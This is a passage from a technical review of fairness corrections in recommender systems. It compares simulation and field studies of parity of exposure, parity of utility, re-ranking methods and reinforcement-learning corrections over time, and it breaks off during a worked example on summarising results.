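Each of the three quantities runs from 0 to 1. Distance measures how much two people differ on 30 invented traits, and members of the same group tend to differ less. (The paper gives the last term as similarity with a weight of −5, which would make similar people less likely to connect. The rest of the paper only makes sense if the weight applies to distance.) The system then chooses a list of 20 people to serve the viewer as well as possible, subject to any fairness rule. A second calculation, with new random noise and an adjustment for position in the list, decides which of the 20 the viewer connects with.

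The weights in this formula stay fixed, but new connections change the next scores, which creates a feedback loop. A larger network helps members in three ways: they ask for lists more often, connect with more of the people on them, and appear on more lists because they share contacts with more people.

### What parity of exposure changed

Akpinar and colleagues ran three versions of the system ten times each, from the same starting networks. Each connection has two ends, one for the viewer and one for the recommended member:

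| | No correction | Parity of exposure | Parity of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's share of exposure | 75.5% | 66.3% | – |
| Majority's share of recommended members who gained a connection | Rose over time | Above 65% | 65.4% |
| Majority's share of all new connection ends | Rose over time | Above 65% | 68.7% |
| Average minority network at the end, compared with no correction | – | +2.1 | +2.6 |
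| Gap in average network size | Grew fastest | Grew more slowly | Grew most slowly |

Without a correction, the majority's lead in average network size grew from 30 to 60 percent. Within each group, the members who gained most tended to have started with large networks.

Parity of exposure brought the majority's share of exposure down to 66.3 percent, close to its 65 percent share of members. The gap in network size still grew, even though the lists would have passed a static test. Minority members started with about 26 connections and ended, on average, with only 2.1 more than they would have had without the correction. The median gain was 1, which suggests that much of the benefit went to minority members who were already well connected.

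The correction removed one of the three advantages of having a large network, the greater chance of appearing on a list. Majority members still asked for lists more often and accepted more of the people on them. Users were also more likely to connect with a recommended person who belonged to the majority, since the two tended to share more contacts.

### Parity of utility

The second correction takes these different responses into account. It comes from Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces*, who worked at LinkedIn. If *u(d)* is the probability that the viewer connects with member *d* once recommended, and *E(d)* is that member's exposure, parity of utility requires

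$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A} u(d)\,E(d) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{d \in B} u(d)\,E(d)$$

Like equality of impact, this rule gives more exposure to a group that gets fewer responses. The system recalculates the probabilities for every list from the current network, so each group's exposure can change.

The correction worked as intended for recommended members. The majority made up 65.4 percent of those who gained a connection, almost exactly its share of the population. But each connection has two ends, the viewer and the recommended member, and the majority's share of all new connection ends was 68.7 percent. Out of 1,000 new connections, about 654 would have a majority member on the recommended side and about 720 would have one on the viewing side, for a total of 1,374 out of 2,000 ends. Nearly all the remaining imbalance therefore came from the viewers, whom the correction did not cover.

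It is less clear whether the majority's percentage lead also kept growing. The majority made up 65 percent of the members and started with a 30 percent lead, so it already held about 71 percent of all connection ends. If it received only 68.7 percent of the new ones, its share should have fallen, even as the absolute gap widened. Akpinar and colleagues report that its share rose. The 68.7 percent figure is an average over time steps rather than over connections, so both results can be true if most new connections formed late in the run, when the majority's share of them was higher.

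Even equal gains would not have closed the absolute gap. If every member gained 50 connections, the averages would rise to 84 and 76, still 8 apart, although the relative lead would fall to about 11 percent. Basu and colleagues also describe a version of parity of utility that keeps a running total for each group over many lists. It requires the totals to rise by equal amounts, so it would preserve any existing gap between them.

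Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the viewers' side needs its own correction, but they do not test one. A platform might be reluctant to use one, since making lists less useful to some viewers would work against the recommender's purpose. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simulation is too complex to analyze exactly, so Akpinar and colleagues also studied a much simpler growth model. They adapted it from Avin, Daltrophe and colleagues (2020), whose *Mixed preferential attachment model* combines group preferences with a tendency for well-connected people to attract new connections.

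At each step, one newcomer joins the network and belongs to the minority with probability *r*. The system recommends one existing member at a time, chosen with probability proportional to their number of connections. Newcomers from the majority accept a recommended member of their own group with probability *p*₀ and a member of the other group with probability 1 − *p*₀. For newcomers from the minority, the probabilities are *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₁. If the newcomer declines, the system recommends someone else, and this repeats until the newcomer has made one connection.

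Let *e* be the minority's share of recommendations. The probabilities that a minority newcomer (*a*) and a majority newcomer (*b*) end up connecting with a minority member are

$$a = \frac{e\,p_1}{e\,p_1 + (1-e)(1-p_1)}, \qquad b = \frac{e\,(1-p_0)}{e\,(1-p_0) + (1-e)\,p_0}$$

Half of all connection ends belong to newcomers and half to recommended members. The minority's long-run share of connection ends is therefore

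$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r + r\,a + (1-r)\,b\big)$$

Under parity of exposure, *e* equals *r*, and the formula is equivalent to the theorem Akpinar and colleagues prove. Without a correction, recommendations follow existing connections, so *e* equals α and the equation must be solved numerically.

Suppose the minority makes up 35 percent of newcomers and both groups have an in-group preference of 0.7. Under parity of exposure, each recommendation has these possible outcomes:

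| Newcomer | Connects with a majority member | Connects with a minority member | Minority's share of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 | 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 | 18.75% |
| Minority | 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 | 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 | 55.7% |

Because 65 percent of newcomers come from the majority, the minority gets 0.65 × 18.75 + 0.35 × 55.7 = 31.7 percent of the connections on the recommended side, although it makes up 35 percent of the recommendations. Averaging this with its 35 percent of newcomers gives a long-run share of 33.3 percent, compared with 32.2 percent without a correction and a fair share of 35 percent. Parity reduces the majority's lead in average network size from about 13 to 8 percent.

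Both groups in this example prefer their own members equally strongly, but this hurts only the minority. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, analysed essentially the same growth rule without a fairness correction and attribute the asymmetry to competition. Most newcomers belong to the majority and prefer their own group, while minority members compete with many popular majority members even for newcomers from their own group. The disadvantage is greatest at a preference of around 0.8 and disappears at 0.5, where group membership makes no difference, and at 1, where the groups no longer compete.

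Under the theorem, the minority's share settles at the same value however the network starts, so in this model the gap between the group averages doesn't grow forever. But the gap between early majority members and early minority members keeps growing. The model implies that under parity of exposure, by the time the network is 100 times larger, an early majority member has about 10.6 times as many connections as it started with, and an early minority member about 8.9 times as many.

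The result is sensitive to the preferences. If the minority's preference were about 0.78 instead of 0.7, both groups would end up with the same average network size, with or without the correction. If the majority's preference were 0.55 and the minority's 0.7, the minority would end up with larger networks on average. The model explains why equal exposure can bring unequal connections to the people recommended. But each newcomer in the model looks for a connection only once and always makes exactly one, so it leaves out the effect of more active viewers, which is the main cause of the remaining gap in the simulation.

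### Does a correction have to adapt?

Akpinar and colleagues also look for a correction that would make average network sizes equal in the growth model. They add a filter that rejects some candidates before the newcomer sees them, so that every newcomer has probability *r* of connecting with a minority member. Candidates come up in proportion to their number of connections, so the mix changes as the network grows. A filter tuned to the first month's mix would reject too many or too few minority members later. Akpinar and colleagues therefore conclude that a lasting correction must change with the state of the network.

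That is true of their filter, but the growth model does not strictly require it. In the worked example, a fixed quota would also work. If minority members made up 39.1 percent of all recommendations, the formula above would give them a long-run share of 0.35. The quota stays correct only if preferences don't change. In the main simulation, the chance of a connection changes with people's networks, so a fixed quota would probably become outdated, and the case for adapting is much stronger.

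Adapting the correction is also not enough if it targets the wrong quantity. Enforcing parity of utility with up-to-date probabilities for every list still left a growing gap. De Pasquale and colleagues likewise argue that no correction helps in every system, because the right choice depends on each system's feedback.

The quota of 39.1 percent breaks parity of exposure, since the minority is only 35 percent of members. In the growth model, an operator has to choose between equal exposure and equal networks unless it recommends people only to members of their own group. Akpinar and colleagues reject that option as undesirable, and a simulation by Karimi and colleagues illustrates a drawback. When the groups were almost completely separate, information took far longer to pass between them. Average network size therefore doesn't fully measure what people get from a network.

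*Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people pass on job opportunities they can't use, and a recommendation removes the effort of making a connection. Inequality can grow even if nobody prefers their own group, because privileged people have more to offer and may connect only with each other. Recommending links between the groups reduces this inequality. If the initial inequality is large enough, it also increases the total number of opportunities that people use, since fewer opportunities go to people who already have one.

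### What if the majority is not more active?

The simulation assumes that people with larger networks see more lists and accept more recommendations. This is plausible, but Akpinar and colleagues concede that someone with a very large network might stop looking and wait for invitations. They report results for only one set of weights, so it is unclear how strong the assumed effect must be for the gap to grow. Their analysis suggests that parity of utility could be enough if viewers from both groups behaved alike.

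In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) made the opposite assumption. They sampled 500,000 users from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and changed some links and group labels to create different starting conditions. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of the users received three recommendations and accepted about one, regardless of how many connections they had. Even without a fairness correction, a minority with strong in-group ties received more exposure than its size warranted, and its advantage grew over time, even when the majority also favoured its own members.

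The starting networks can explain much of this apparent contradiction with Akpinar and colleagues. In the Tuenti network where both groups favoured links to their own members, each group kept 90 percent of its links inside the group, and the minority made up 30 percent of users. If everyone has equally many outgoing links, the minority receives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 percent of them. In Akpinar's starting network, only about 43 percent of the minority's links stayed inside the group. Comparing the two studies therefore does not isolate the effect of assuming an active majority, which would require testing the same network with and without that assumption.

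A group can also have higher average exposure while most of its members gain little. In the Tuenti network with a minority of 10 percent, the best-connected 1 percent of that minority received more than three quarters of the group's exposure after only five rounds.

Other simulations leave open which group benefits. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), four of five contact recommenders reduced minorities' visibility more often than majorities'. One of the four, a collaborative filtering method, did so when the minority had the stronger in-group ties, the same condition in which Fabbri and colleagues found that collaborative filtering helped. However, the studies use different measures, as the 2026 paper measures who reaches the top tenth of the network by importance, not shares of recommendations.

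### How little real platforms reveal

In *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, Cao, Helic and colleagues (2024) retrained several algorithms on three real networks as the networks grew: emails at the energy company Enron, shared board memberships in Norway, and joint papers in computer science. Women were the minority in all three. Their share of recommendations moved closer to half over time, mainly because their share of the network rose. Relative to group size, exposure did not become fairer in the Enron and Norwegian networks, and it became slightly less fair in the computer science network.

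In the Enron and Norwegian networks, most algorithms recommended women more often than random selection would have. Uncorrected systems therefore do not always overexpose the majority the way Akpinar's did. But these results come from replaying recorded networks, so they cannot show whether a correction would have lasted.

Akpinar's simulation leaves out the connections people make without a recommender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, included such connections in a simulation and compared each network with one that had grown without recommendations. Recommending friends of friends made people's numbers of connections more equal at first, but much less equal later. Some effects persisted after the recommendations stopped, because the links they had created still influenced whom people met. Akpinar and colleagues made no such comparison,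 so their runs can show how a correction changes the gap, but not how much of the gap the recommender causes in a network that would also grow without it.

Evidence from real platforms is scarce and mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which everyone gained connections after Twitter launched "Who To Follow" in 2010, but the most popular users gained the most. On Flickr and Tumblr, by contrast, recommended links favoured popular users less than links people made on their own. Neither study could show what would have happened on the same platform without recommendations. A/B tests have a comparison group, but on a social network the test groups influence each other.

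The closest field test comes from LinkedIn. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) reports an A/B test of two corrections meant to give less active members a better chance of being recommended. The one based on equal opportunity increased invitations to these members by 5.72 percent and accepted invitations by 4.85 percent, with no statistically significant change for frequent users. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* gives similar figures and identifies the product as "People You May Know".

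The test shows that a correction can bring more connections to people the system neglects, at least in the short term. But it compared members by activity rather than by gender or another demographic trait, and the results give only one average effect for each correction. They therefore don't show whether less active members eventually caught up or whether frequent users kept pulling ahead, but more slowly, as the majority did in the simulation.

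## Do fairness corrections last?

Some corrections last as long as the operator keeps applying them. In one simulation, re-ranking the lists in every round helped less popular films for all 50 rounds, but the same corrections often had little effect on sparser data. In other studies, corrections designed for a single round missed newly released items or let exposure accumulate on the same few films.

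"Lasting" can mean that a correction keeps working while it is applied, or that the model learns from responses to the fairer lists, so that its own recommendations improve. Most experiments test only the first.

### Two re-ranking corrections over 50 rounds

Holzleitner and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing eight algorithms and a simple popularity list. The algorithms were Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a user-based neighbour method, NeuMF, MultiVAE, iALS (matrix factorisation for implicit feedback), the linear models EASE and SLIM, and RP3beta, which scores items by following short random paths between users and items. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and gave it a rating close to four stars. The researchers ran each simulation five times and averaged the results.

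They tested two corrections that reorder a finished list. The first, xQuAD, divides the catalogue into popular and unpopular items. The popular group is the smallest set of items that accounts for 80 percent of all interactions. xQuAD then builds the list one place at a time and gives a bonus to the kind of item the list still lacks. In simplified form, an item's score is

$$\text{score}(i) = (1-w)\,\text{rel}(i) + w\,\text{bonus}(i)$$

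Here rel(*i*) is the predicted relevance and *w* is the strength of the correction, between 0 and 1. Suppose a hit has a relevance of 0.9 and no bonus, while an unpopular song has a relevance of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5. At *w* = 0.4, the hit still ranks higher, with a score of 0.54 against 0.38, so a weak correction may leave the ranking unchanged. At *w* = 0.6, the unpopular song ranks higher, with 0.42 against 0.36.

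The second correction, Calibration, sorts items into popularity classes and tries to match each user's past mix. If *p* is the mix in the user's history and *q* the mix in a list *L*, it looks for the list with the highest value of

$$(1-w)\sum_{i \in L}\text{rel}(i) \;-\; w\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A fan of hits keeps getting hits, so Calibration does less than xQuAD for unpopular items that few people have found.

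Holzleitner and colleagues tried correction strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. On MovieLens-1M, xQuAD and PopREO both lowered the average popularity of the recommended films throughout the simulation, but only strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 had a notable effect. xQuAD was often better at getting unpopular films into the lists. On Epinions, a product-review site with much sparser data, the corrections often had little effect even at high strength. PopREO could even get worse over time under Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

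The four datasets differ in size and density, and therefore also in how much of the final data the simulation itself produced:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Real ratings per user | Simulated share after 50 rounds | Fairest combination by PopREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 59 | 46% | EASE with xQuAD |
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 96 | 34% | MultiVAE with xQuAD |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 10 | 84% | MultiVAE with xQuAD |
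| Epinions | 8,485 | 8,462 | 35 | 59% | MultiVAE with xQuAD |

The simulated share matters for PopREO because it depends on which items in the test data count as liked. In each round, Holzleitner and colleagues split the accumulated data at random into training and test parts. By the end, most "liked" items in the Epinions test data were random picks from the system's earlier lists. A lasting improvement in PopREO could therefore partly reflect the model getting better at predicting its own past recommendations. Measures based only on which items appear in the lists avoid this problem.

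It is also unclear how the corrections affect accuracy, because the article plots accuracy only for the uncorrected algorithms. Corrections at strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 could reduce it, since they give relevance less than half the weight.

### An early test would have missed the drift

Without a correction, nearly every algorithm concentrated the ratings on fewer items over time. The one consistent exception was NeuMF on the small MovieLens dataset. iALS, the most accurate algorithm in the long run, avoided the most popular items on MovieLens-1M and Epinions but also hardly ever recommended very unpopular ones. NeuMF and MultiVAE recommended unpopular items most often.

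RP3beta is the clearest example of why the timing of a test matters. On Epinions, it covered unpopular items well at the start, and the ratings at first became more evenly spread. But after a few rounds, it increasingly recommended popular items. A single test at the start would have suggested that it was a good choice for lesser-known products and needed no correction.

Holzleitner and colleagues do not explain this drift. One possible cause is that they tuned each algorithm only at the beginning. RP3beta penalizes popular items, and a penalty that suits the original data may be too weak once the simulation has more than doubled the number of ratings. Retuning the algorithm during the run would test this explanation.

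Another of their results is weaker evidence of growing bias. They note that a random recommender would add about one rating per item in each round on Epinions, whereas the average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster. But this would happen even if every item kept the same share of ratings. After 50 rounds, the dataset is 2.4 times its original size, so an item that started with 500 ratings and kept its share would have about 1,200. The Gini index avoids this problem because it doesn't change when all counts grow by the same factor.

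Comparing corrected and uncorrected lists in the same round also avoids the problem, because both datasets have grown by the same amount. The finding that the corrections lasted on MovieLens-1M is based on this kind of comparison.

### When the model learns from the correction

Holzleitner and colleagues left the corrections on for the whole run, so their results do not show whether the models themselves became fairer. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, looked for such a change in music recommendation. After interviewing musicians, who named gender imbalance as a major problem, they examined listening data from Last.fm, including one dataset with 220,000 users and 12,000 artists.

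According to LiveWire's *Music Recommendation Algorithms Are Unfair to Female Artists*, only a quarter of the artists in the listening histories were women. The recommender gave women even less prominence, on average recommending six or seven songs by men before the first by a woman.

The correction moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places. If the first woman is at number seven, moving the men down by three places puts her at about number four. Moving them down by seven puts her first. The order within each gender stays the same.

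In the simulation, users who saw the re-ranked lists listened to more women. *Break the Loop*, a summary from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the recommender eventually learned from this change. This feedback loop can also reinforce an imbalance, but here it made the recommender's own ranking fairer and left the re-ranking less to correct.

An operator could check for this effect by measuring the fairness of the lists before and after re-ranking. If only the re-ranked lists are fair, the improvement will probably disappear when the operator switches the correction off. If the original lists have improved too, a smaller correction may be enough in later rounds.

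The result depends on simulated listeners accepting some of the women artists they now see near the top of their recommendations. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) therefore varied both the re-ranking strategy and the choice model, which determines how listeners pick songs. They found that the re-ranking strategy affected fairness over time more than the choice model did. This makes the result less dependent on one rule for choosing songs, though real listeners might behave differently from all the simulated ones. Stoecker and colleagues classify the study as measuring only fairness, so it provides little evidence about whether listeners got worse recommendations.

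### Fair in each round, uneven over time

A correction can work in every round and still help the same few items each time. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* tests how much this matters over 600 rounds of recommendation on MovieLens-1M. In each round, matrix factorisation generates 40 candidate films per user, and a correction called Discrepancy Minimization selects ten of them. It sets a target for how often each film should appear and searches for lists that come close to the targets without losing much relevance.

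The static version gives every proposed film the same target in each round. With 6,040 users and ten places each, there are 60,400 places to fill. If the proposals include 2,000 different films, the target is 30 places per film. The dynamic version divides this target by the exposure the film has already received:

$$\text{target}_t(i) = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{equal target}}{\text{total exposure of } i \text{ so far}} \right\rfloor$$

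The brackets mean rounding down. A film with a total exposure of 10 gets a target of 3, while a film with a total of 60 gets a target of 0.

Both versions put many more distinct films into the lists than uncorrected matrix factorisation did, but were slightly less accurate. In any one round, the dynamic version was only slightly fairer than the static one, but over all rounds combined it had a clear advantage, showing more of the catalogue and spreading exposure more evenly.

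This does not contradict the lasting effects that Holzleitner and colleagues found on MovieLens-1M. They measured each round separately, and by that standard the static version of Discrepancy Minimization also kept working. It fell short on cumulative exposure, which they did not measure. An artist who lives on royalties probably cares more about cumulative exposure than about exposure in each round.

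If its formula is taken literally, the dynamic rule stops distinguishing between most films after a few rounds. A place in a list of ten is worth about 0.45 on average, so the average film's total exposure passes its equal target in the third round. From then on, rounding down gives most films a target of 0. Using the rule over many rounds would probably require rescaling the targets. The method also ignores whether people like the films, as parity of exposure does.

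Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, offer a more flexible way to use past exposure. An operator sets a goal for a whole period, such as giving local artists 30 percent of a month's exposure, and an algorithm keeps track of progress. If local artists have received only 27 percent after 20 days of a 30-day month, they need 36 percent over the last ten. The system can give them more exposure for requests where this costs the user little, and less where it costs a lot. Formally, it tries to maximise

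$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t \;-\; \phi \,\max\!\left(0,\; \tau - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)$$

where *u*ₜ is the usefulness of the list for request *t*, *c*ₜ the exposure it gives to local artists, τ the target and φ the penalty for each unit of missing exposure. Brantley and colleagues developed three algorithms for this task, one of which plans ahead for predictable changes in demand. All three performed well on synthetic and real data. In their model, however, the lists do not influence what later users want, so choosing a target that actually helps local artists is up to the operator.

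### When unpopular items become popular

A correction based on popularity groups also has to account for items that change groups. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* uses reinforcement learning for this. One part of the system chooses the films, a second estimates how many clicks those choices will bring over time, and a third estimates how many popular films they will include. The system is trained to maximize expected clicks while keeping the number of popular films below a limit.

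If popular films may have at most α times the total exposure of unpopular ones, they can fill at most α/(1 + α) of the places. The researchers counted the top 20 percent of films as popular, so equal exposure per film would mean α = 0.25 and a limit of 20 percent. They tested limits of 100, 80 and 40 percent, so even the strictest one allowed popular films twice their proportional share.

They first tested the trained system on MovieLens with fixed groups. The table compares it with matrix factorisation, both uncorrected and with a re-ranking method based on the work of Singh and Joachims. The values are for lists of 20 films, first on the dataset with 100,000 ratings and then on the one with a million:

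| Method | Accuracy (NDCG) | Popular films' share of places | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.057 / 0.046 | 100% / 100% | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Matrix factorisation, re-ranked | 0.044 / 0.040 | 91% / 99% | 0.83 / 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning, limit 100% | 0.093 / 0.064 | 86% / 92% | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, limit 80% | 0.071 / 0.051 | 66% / 71% | 0.95 / 0.97 |
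| Reinforcement learning, limit 40% | 0.029 / 0.035 | 37% / 61% | 0.73 / 0.88 |

A limit of 100 percent excludes nothing, so the gain in accuracy at that setting comes from the learning method, not the fairness constraint. At 80 percent, the system was still more accurate than matrix factorisation and gave unpopular films about a third of the places. At 40 percent, it was about half as accurate as matrix factorisation on the smaller dataset and missed the limit by a wide margin on the larger one.

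Which method is fairer also depends on the measure. With a limit of 80 percent, reinforcement learning gave unpopular films far more places than the re-ranking did. But its Gini index was higher, so exposure was spread less evenly across individual films. The extra places probably went to only a few unpopular films.

The long-term test then ran for 400 recommendations per user, and the popularity groups changed along the way. Reinforcement learning ended with a lower Gini index, fewer popular films and higher accuracy than the re-ranking, but its results fluctuated more from step to step. The re-ranking improved whenever the researchers updated the groups, then levelled off until the next update.

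This supports updating a correction often, but the comparison put re-ranking at a disadvantage to reinforcement learning. The re-ranking method got new group labels only after every 100 recommendations, because its lists take so long to compute. It could also choose only from a shortlist produced by matrix factorisation, which was strongly biased towards popular films. A faster re-ranking method with a longer shortlist might have done better. The researchers were unsure whether the gap would eventually close.

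### Corrections for groups of users

The corrections described so far are meant to help items or artists. In *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead tried to keep recommendations equally accurate for two groups of users. They compared men with women on MovieLens, and customers who wear small sizes with those who wear large sizes at the clothing retailer ModCloth. Men and small-size customers are the majority groups.

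Their method, FADE, adds a fairness term to training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,h_A - h_B}\right)$$

Here *h*_A and *h*_B measure, for the advantaged group *A* and the disadvantaged group *B*, how often the system ranks an item the user chose above a few items the user did not choose. The loss grows as *A*'s lead over *B* grows. Ordinary ranking measures are unsuitable for this kind of training because they jump when two items swap places, so Yoo and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

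FADE also trains only on the newest data at each update. Yoo and colleagues analyse a version in which every update multiplies the weight of older data by a number γ below 1. With γ = 0.8, the weight of the original data falls to 0.33 after five updates. This helps the model follow changing tastes but makes it depend on small recent samples. Based on their theory, they recommend retraining from scratch whenever accuracy begins to drop.

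FADE was tested in a replay with seven periods. It reduced the accuracy gap by 49 percent on average compared with the same updates without the fairness term, and the gap generally stayed low over time. Overall accuracy fell by 2.4 percent. Adding the fairness term to full retraining reduced the gap by 48 percent, but this retraining took about 270 times as long as FADE.

Most of the improvement came from worse recommendations for the advantaged group. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percent on average for that group and rose by 2.1 percent for the disadvantaged group. If men start at 0.40 and women at 0.36, these changes would bring them to about 0.39 and 0.37. The gap would shrink by about half, but women would gain less than 0.01. Whether this is worth the loss to men depends on why the gap is unfair.

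Re-ranking did much worse in this study, often leaving the gap about as large as it was with no correction. Yoo and colleagues explain that the original lists were already too unfair. If the model underestimates how much a woman would like a film, the film may not be among the candidates, and reordering cannot add it. The same limit may help explain why xQuAD and Calibration achieved so little on Epinions, where the model has less data on most items.

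Because the test was a replay, the results show that the correction can keep up with new data and changing tastes, but not what happens when the correction itself changes what users click.

### Items that arrive later

New items are a harder test for a correction, because the system has no user responses to them yet. In *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used two datasets from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou and one from the games platform Steam. They trained on the older half of the data and divided the rest into five stages, each with new items. A simulated user accepted a recommended item if they noticed it and the real user had chosen it in the stored data. Simulated users were less likely to notice items further down the list.

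Their method, FairAgent, also uses reinforcement learning. It first looks at how often a user has chosen new items in the past and fills the pool of candidates in the same proportion. If 40 percent of the user's choices were new items, so are about 40 percent of the candidates. The system then picks items one by one, and the reward for each pick is

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \alpha R_{\text{fair}} + \beta R_{\text{new}}$$

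The accuracy reward is higher when the user accepts an item near the top of the list. The fairness reward is positive when a pick brings the balance of old and new items closer to the balance in the user's history. The last term gives a reward for new items even if the user ignores them, and a larger one if the user accepts them.

The results for systems based on matrix factorisation, averaged over the five stages, were as follows. The hit rate measures how often the top 20 places contain something the user chose:

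| Dataset | New items in lists: uncorrected | New items in lists: three static corrections | New items in lists: FairAgent | Hit rate: uncorrected | Hit rate: FairAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec-Small | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| KuaiRec-Large | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Steam | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The static corrections reduce the system's preference for items with many responses, but they don't help it predict who might like an item with none. Guo and colleagues also tried ALDI, an algorithm that uses titles and categories to place new items. On Steam, ALDI without a correction gave new items 8 percent of the places. Adding the static corrections reduced this share to between 0.1 and 5 percent, whereas an operator would want it to rise.

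On the video datasets, fairness and accuracy improved together because users moved to new videos. A system that left out the new videos was both unfair and out of date. Steam users cared more about older games, so there was a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

The loss of accuracy on Steam may be larger than it appears in the table. Guo and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they removed parts of the reward. In that experiment, the 0.51 came from a version without the reward for new items. The complete system had a hit rate of 0.45, which is 16 percent below the uncorrected 0.53, rather than 3 percent. It also gave new games slightly more of the places, at 17 percent.

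In the same experiment, FairAgent still gave new items between 4.5 and 13 percent of the places without the fairness and new-item rewards, so the rewards are only part of the explanation. Reserving room for new items among the candidates probably accounts for much of that share. An operator could try reserving room this way without reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree about whether existing static corrections hold up over time, but they test different things:

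| Study | Who or what should benefit | What the researchers measured | How static corrections performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Unpopular items | Lists in each round | Lasted on dense data at high strength |
| *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* | Individual films | Exposure per round and in total | Worked per round, fell behind in total |
| *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* | Unpopular films | Accumulated exposure | Less well than reinforcement learning |
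| Yoo and colleagues | Women and large-size customers | Accuracy gap in later periods | Re-ranking often changed little |
| Guo and colleagues | New items | Places and accuracy over five stages | Almost no places for new items |

The choice between measuring exposure and measuring outcomes matters most. An operator controls exposure directly, so a correction that equalises it in every round will almost certainly pass a test of exposure in every round. Outcomes can still diverge, as they did in the social network simulated by Akpinar and colleagues, where the majority's lead in connections grew.

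Data density also affects the results. The average MovieLens-1M film in the study by Holzleitner and colleagues had about 200 ratings, compared with 35 for the average Epinions item. With denser data, the system can make a reasonable guess about who would enjoy a less popular film, and re-ranking only has to move that film up the list. Holzleitner and colleagues also removed films with fewer than ten interactions and kept the catalogue fixed, so their positive result does not cover new releases, for which Guo and colleagues found static corrections useless.

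Testing only one correction strength can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. At 0.2 or 0.4, xQuAD and Calibration would have looked like failures on MovieLens-1M. A very strong correction almost always changes the lists but may greatly reduce accuracy, as with the 40 percent limit on popular films. Results are easier to compare when researchers report several strengths and the accuracy at each.

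The researchers' aims may also have affected their findings. The four studies in the table that found static corrections inadequate all proposed a new method and compared it with static ones. Yoo and colleagues had to adapt the static corrections to repeated updates, and Guo and colleagues used corrections designed for a fixed catalogue. Holzleitner and colleagues, who proposed no method of their own, judged existing corrections most favourably. Their dense data may be the main reason, but an independent comparison of all these methods on the same datasets would be more convincing than any of the individual results.

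## How is a dynamic evaluation done, and how far can it be trusted?

A closed-loop simulation can compare two systems under identical conditions, but over many rounds its simulated users can behave less and less like real users. Field tests avoid this problem, but most are short, and their results are harder to interpret than they look.

### The procedure

Suppose a music service wants to know whether re-ranking its lists would help independent artists over a year. A closed-loop simulation could address this in six steps.

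1. Define the harm and the groups. Bauer, Said and Zangerle, in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, document a 2024 seminar at which Michael Ekstrand argued that effective work on fair recommendation starts from specific, well-defined problems. Here the harm is lost royalties, so the researcher should count plays as well as exposure. The researcher also has to decide whether an artist who signs with a major label changes groups.
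2. Choose the length of the simulation and the retraining schedule. If the service retrains its model every week, a year takes 52 rounds. The number of choices per round should be realistic too, or simulated data will soon swamp the real data. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, let each round stand for 30 days and had several of their simulated users pick two films per round, because real users rated about 2.1 films in that time.
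3. Set the choice model and check it. The researcher can fit the model to one part of the log and compare its choices with a later part. It is safer to use several choice models, since none is certain to be right.
4. Add comparison runs. Starting from the same data, the researcher runs the system with the correction, without it, and with a recommender that picks songs at random. A random recommender gives every song the same expected exposure. If the gap in plays grows under it as well, the cause is probably the choice model or the starting data.
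5. Repeat every run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the simulation's chance events. Two systems are easier to compare if they use the same seeds.
6. Report the result for every round, along with the spread between runs.

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, give a rule for the number of runs. If the runs have an average result of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, they keep adding runs until the number of runs *n* satisfies

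$$\frac{1.96\, s}{\bar{x}\sqrt{n}} < 0.05$$

The average is then probably within 5 percent of its true value. If the standard deviation is 40 percent of the average, the rule requires 246 runs. Five runs, the number in the study by Holzleitner and colleagues, would leave a margin of 35 percent. When the average is close to zero, no practical number of runs satisfies the rule, and a fixed margin such as 0.01 makes more sense.

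### Summing up a path

A single number is easier to compare than a whole path, but different numbers can favour different systems. Suppose two systems have these accuracy gaps between women and men:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
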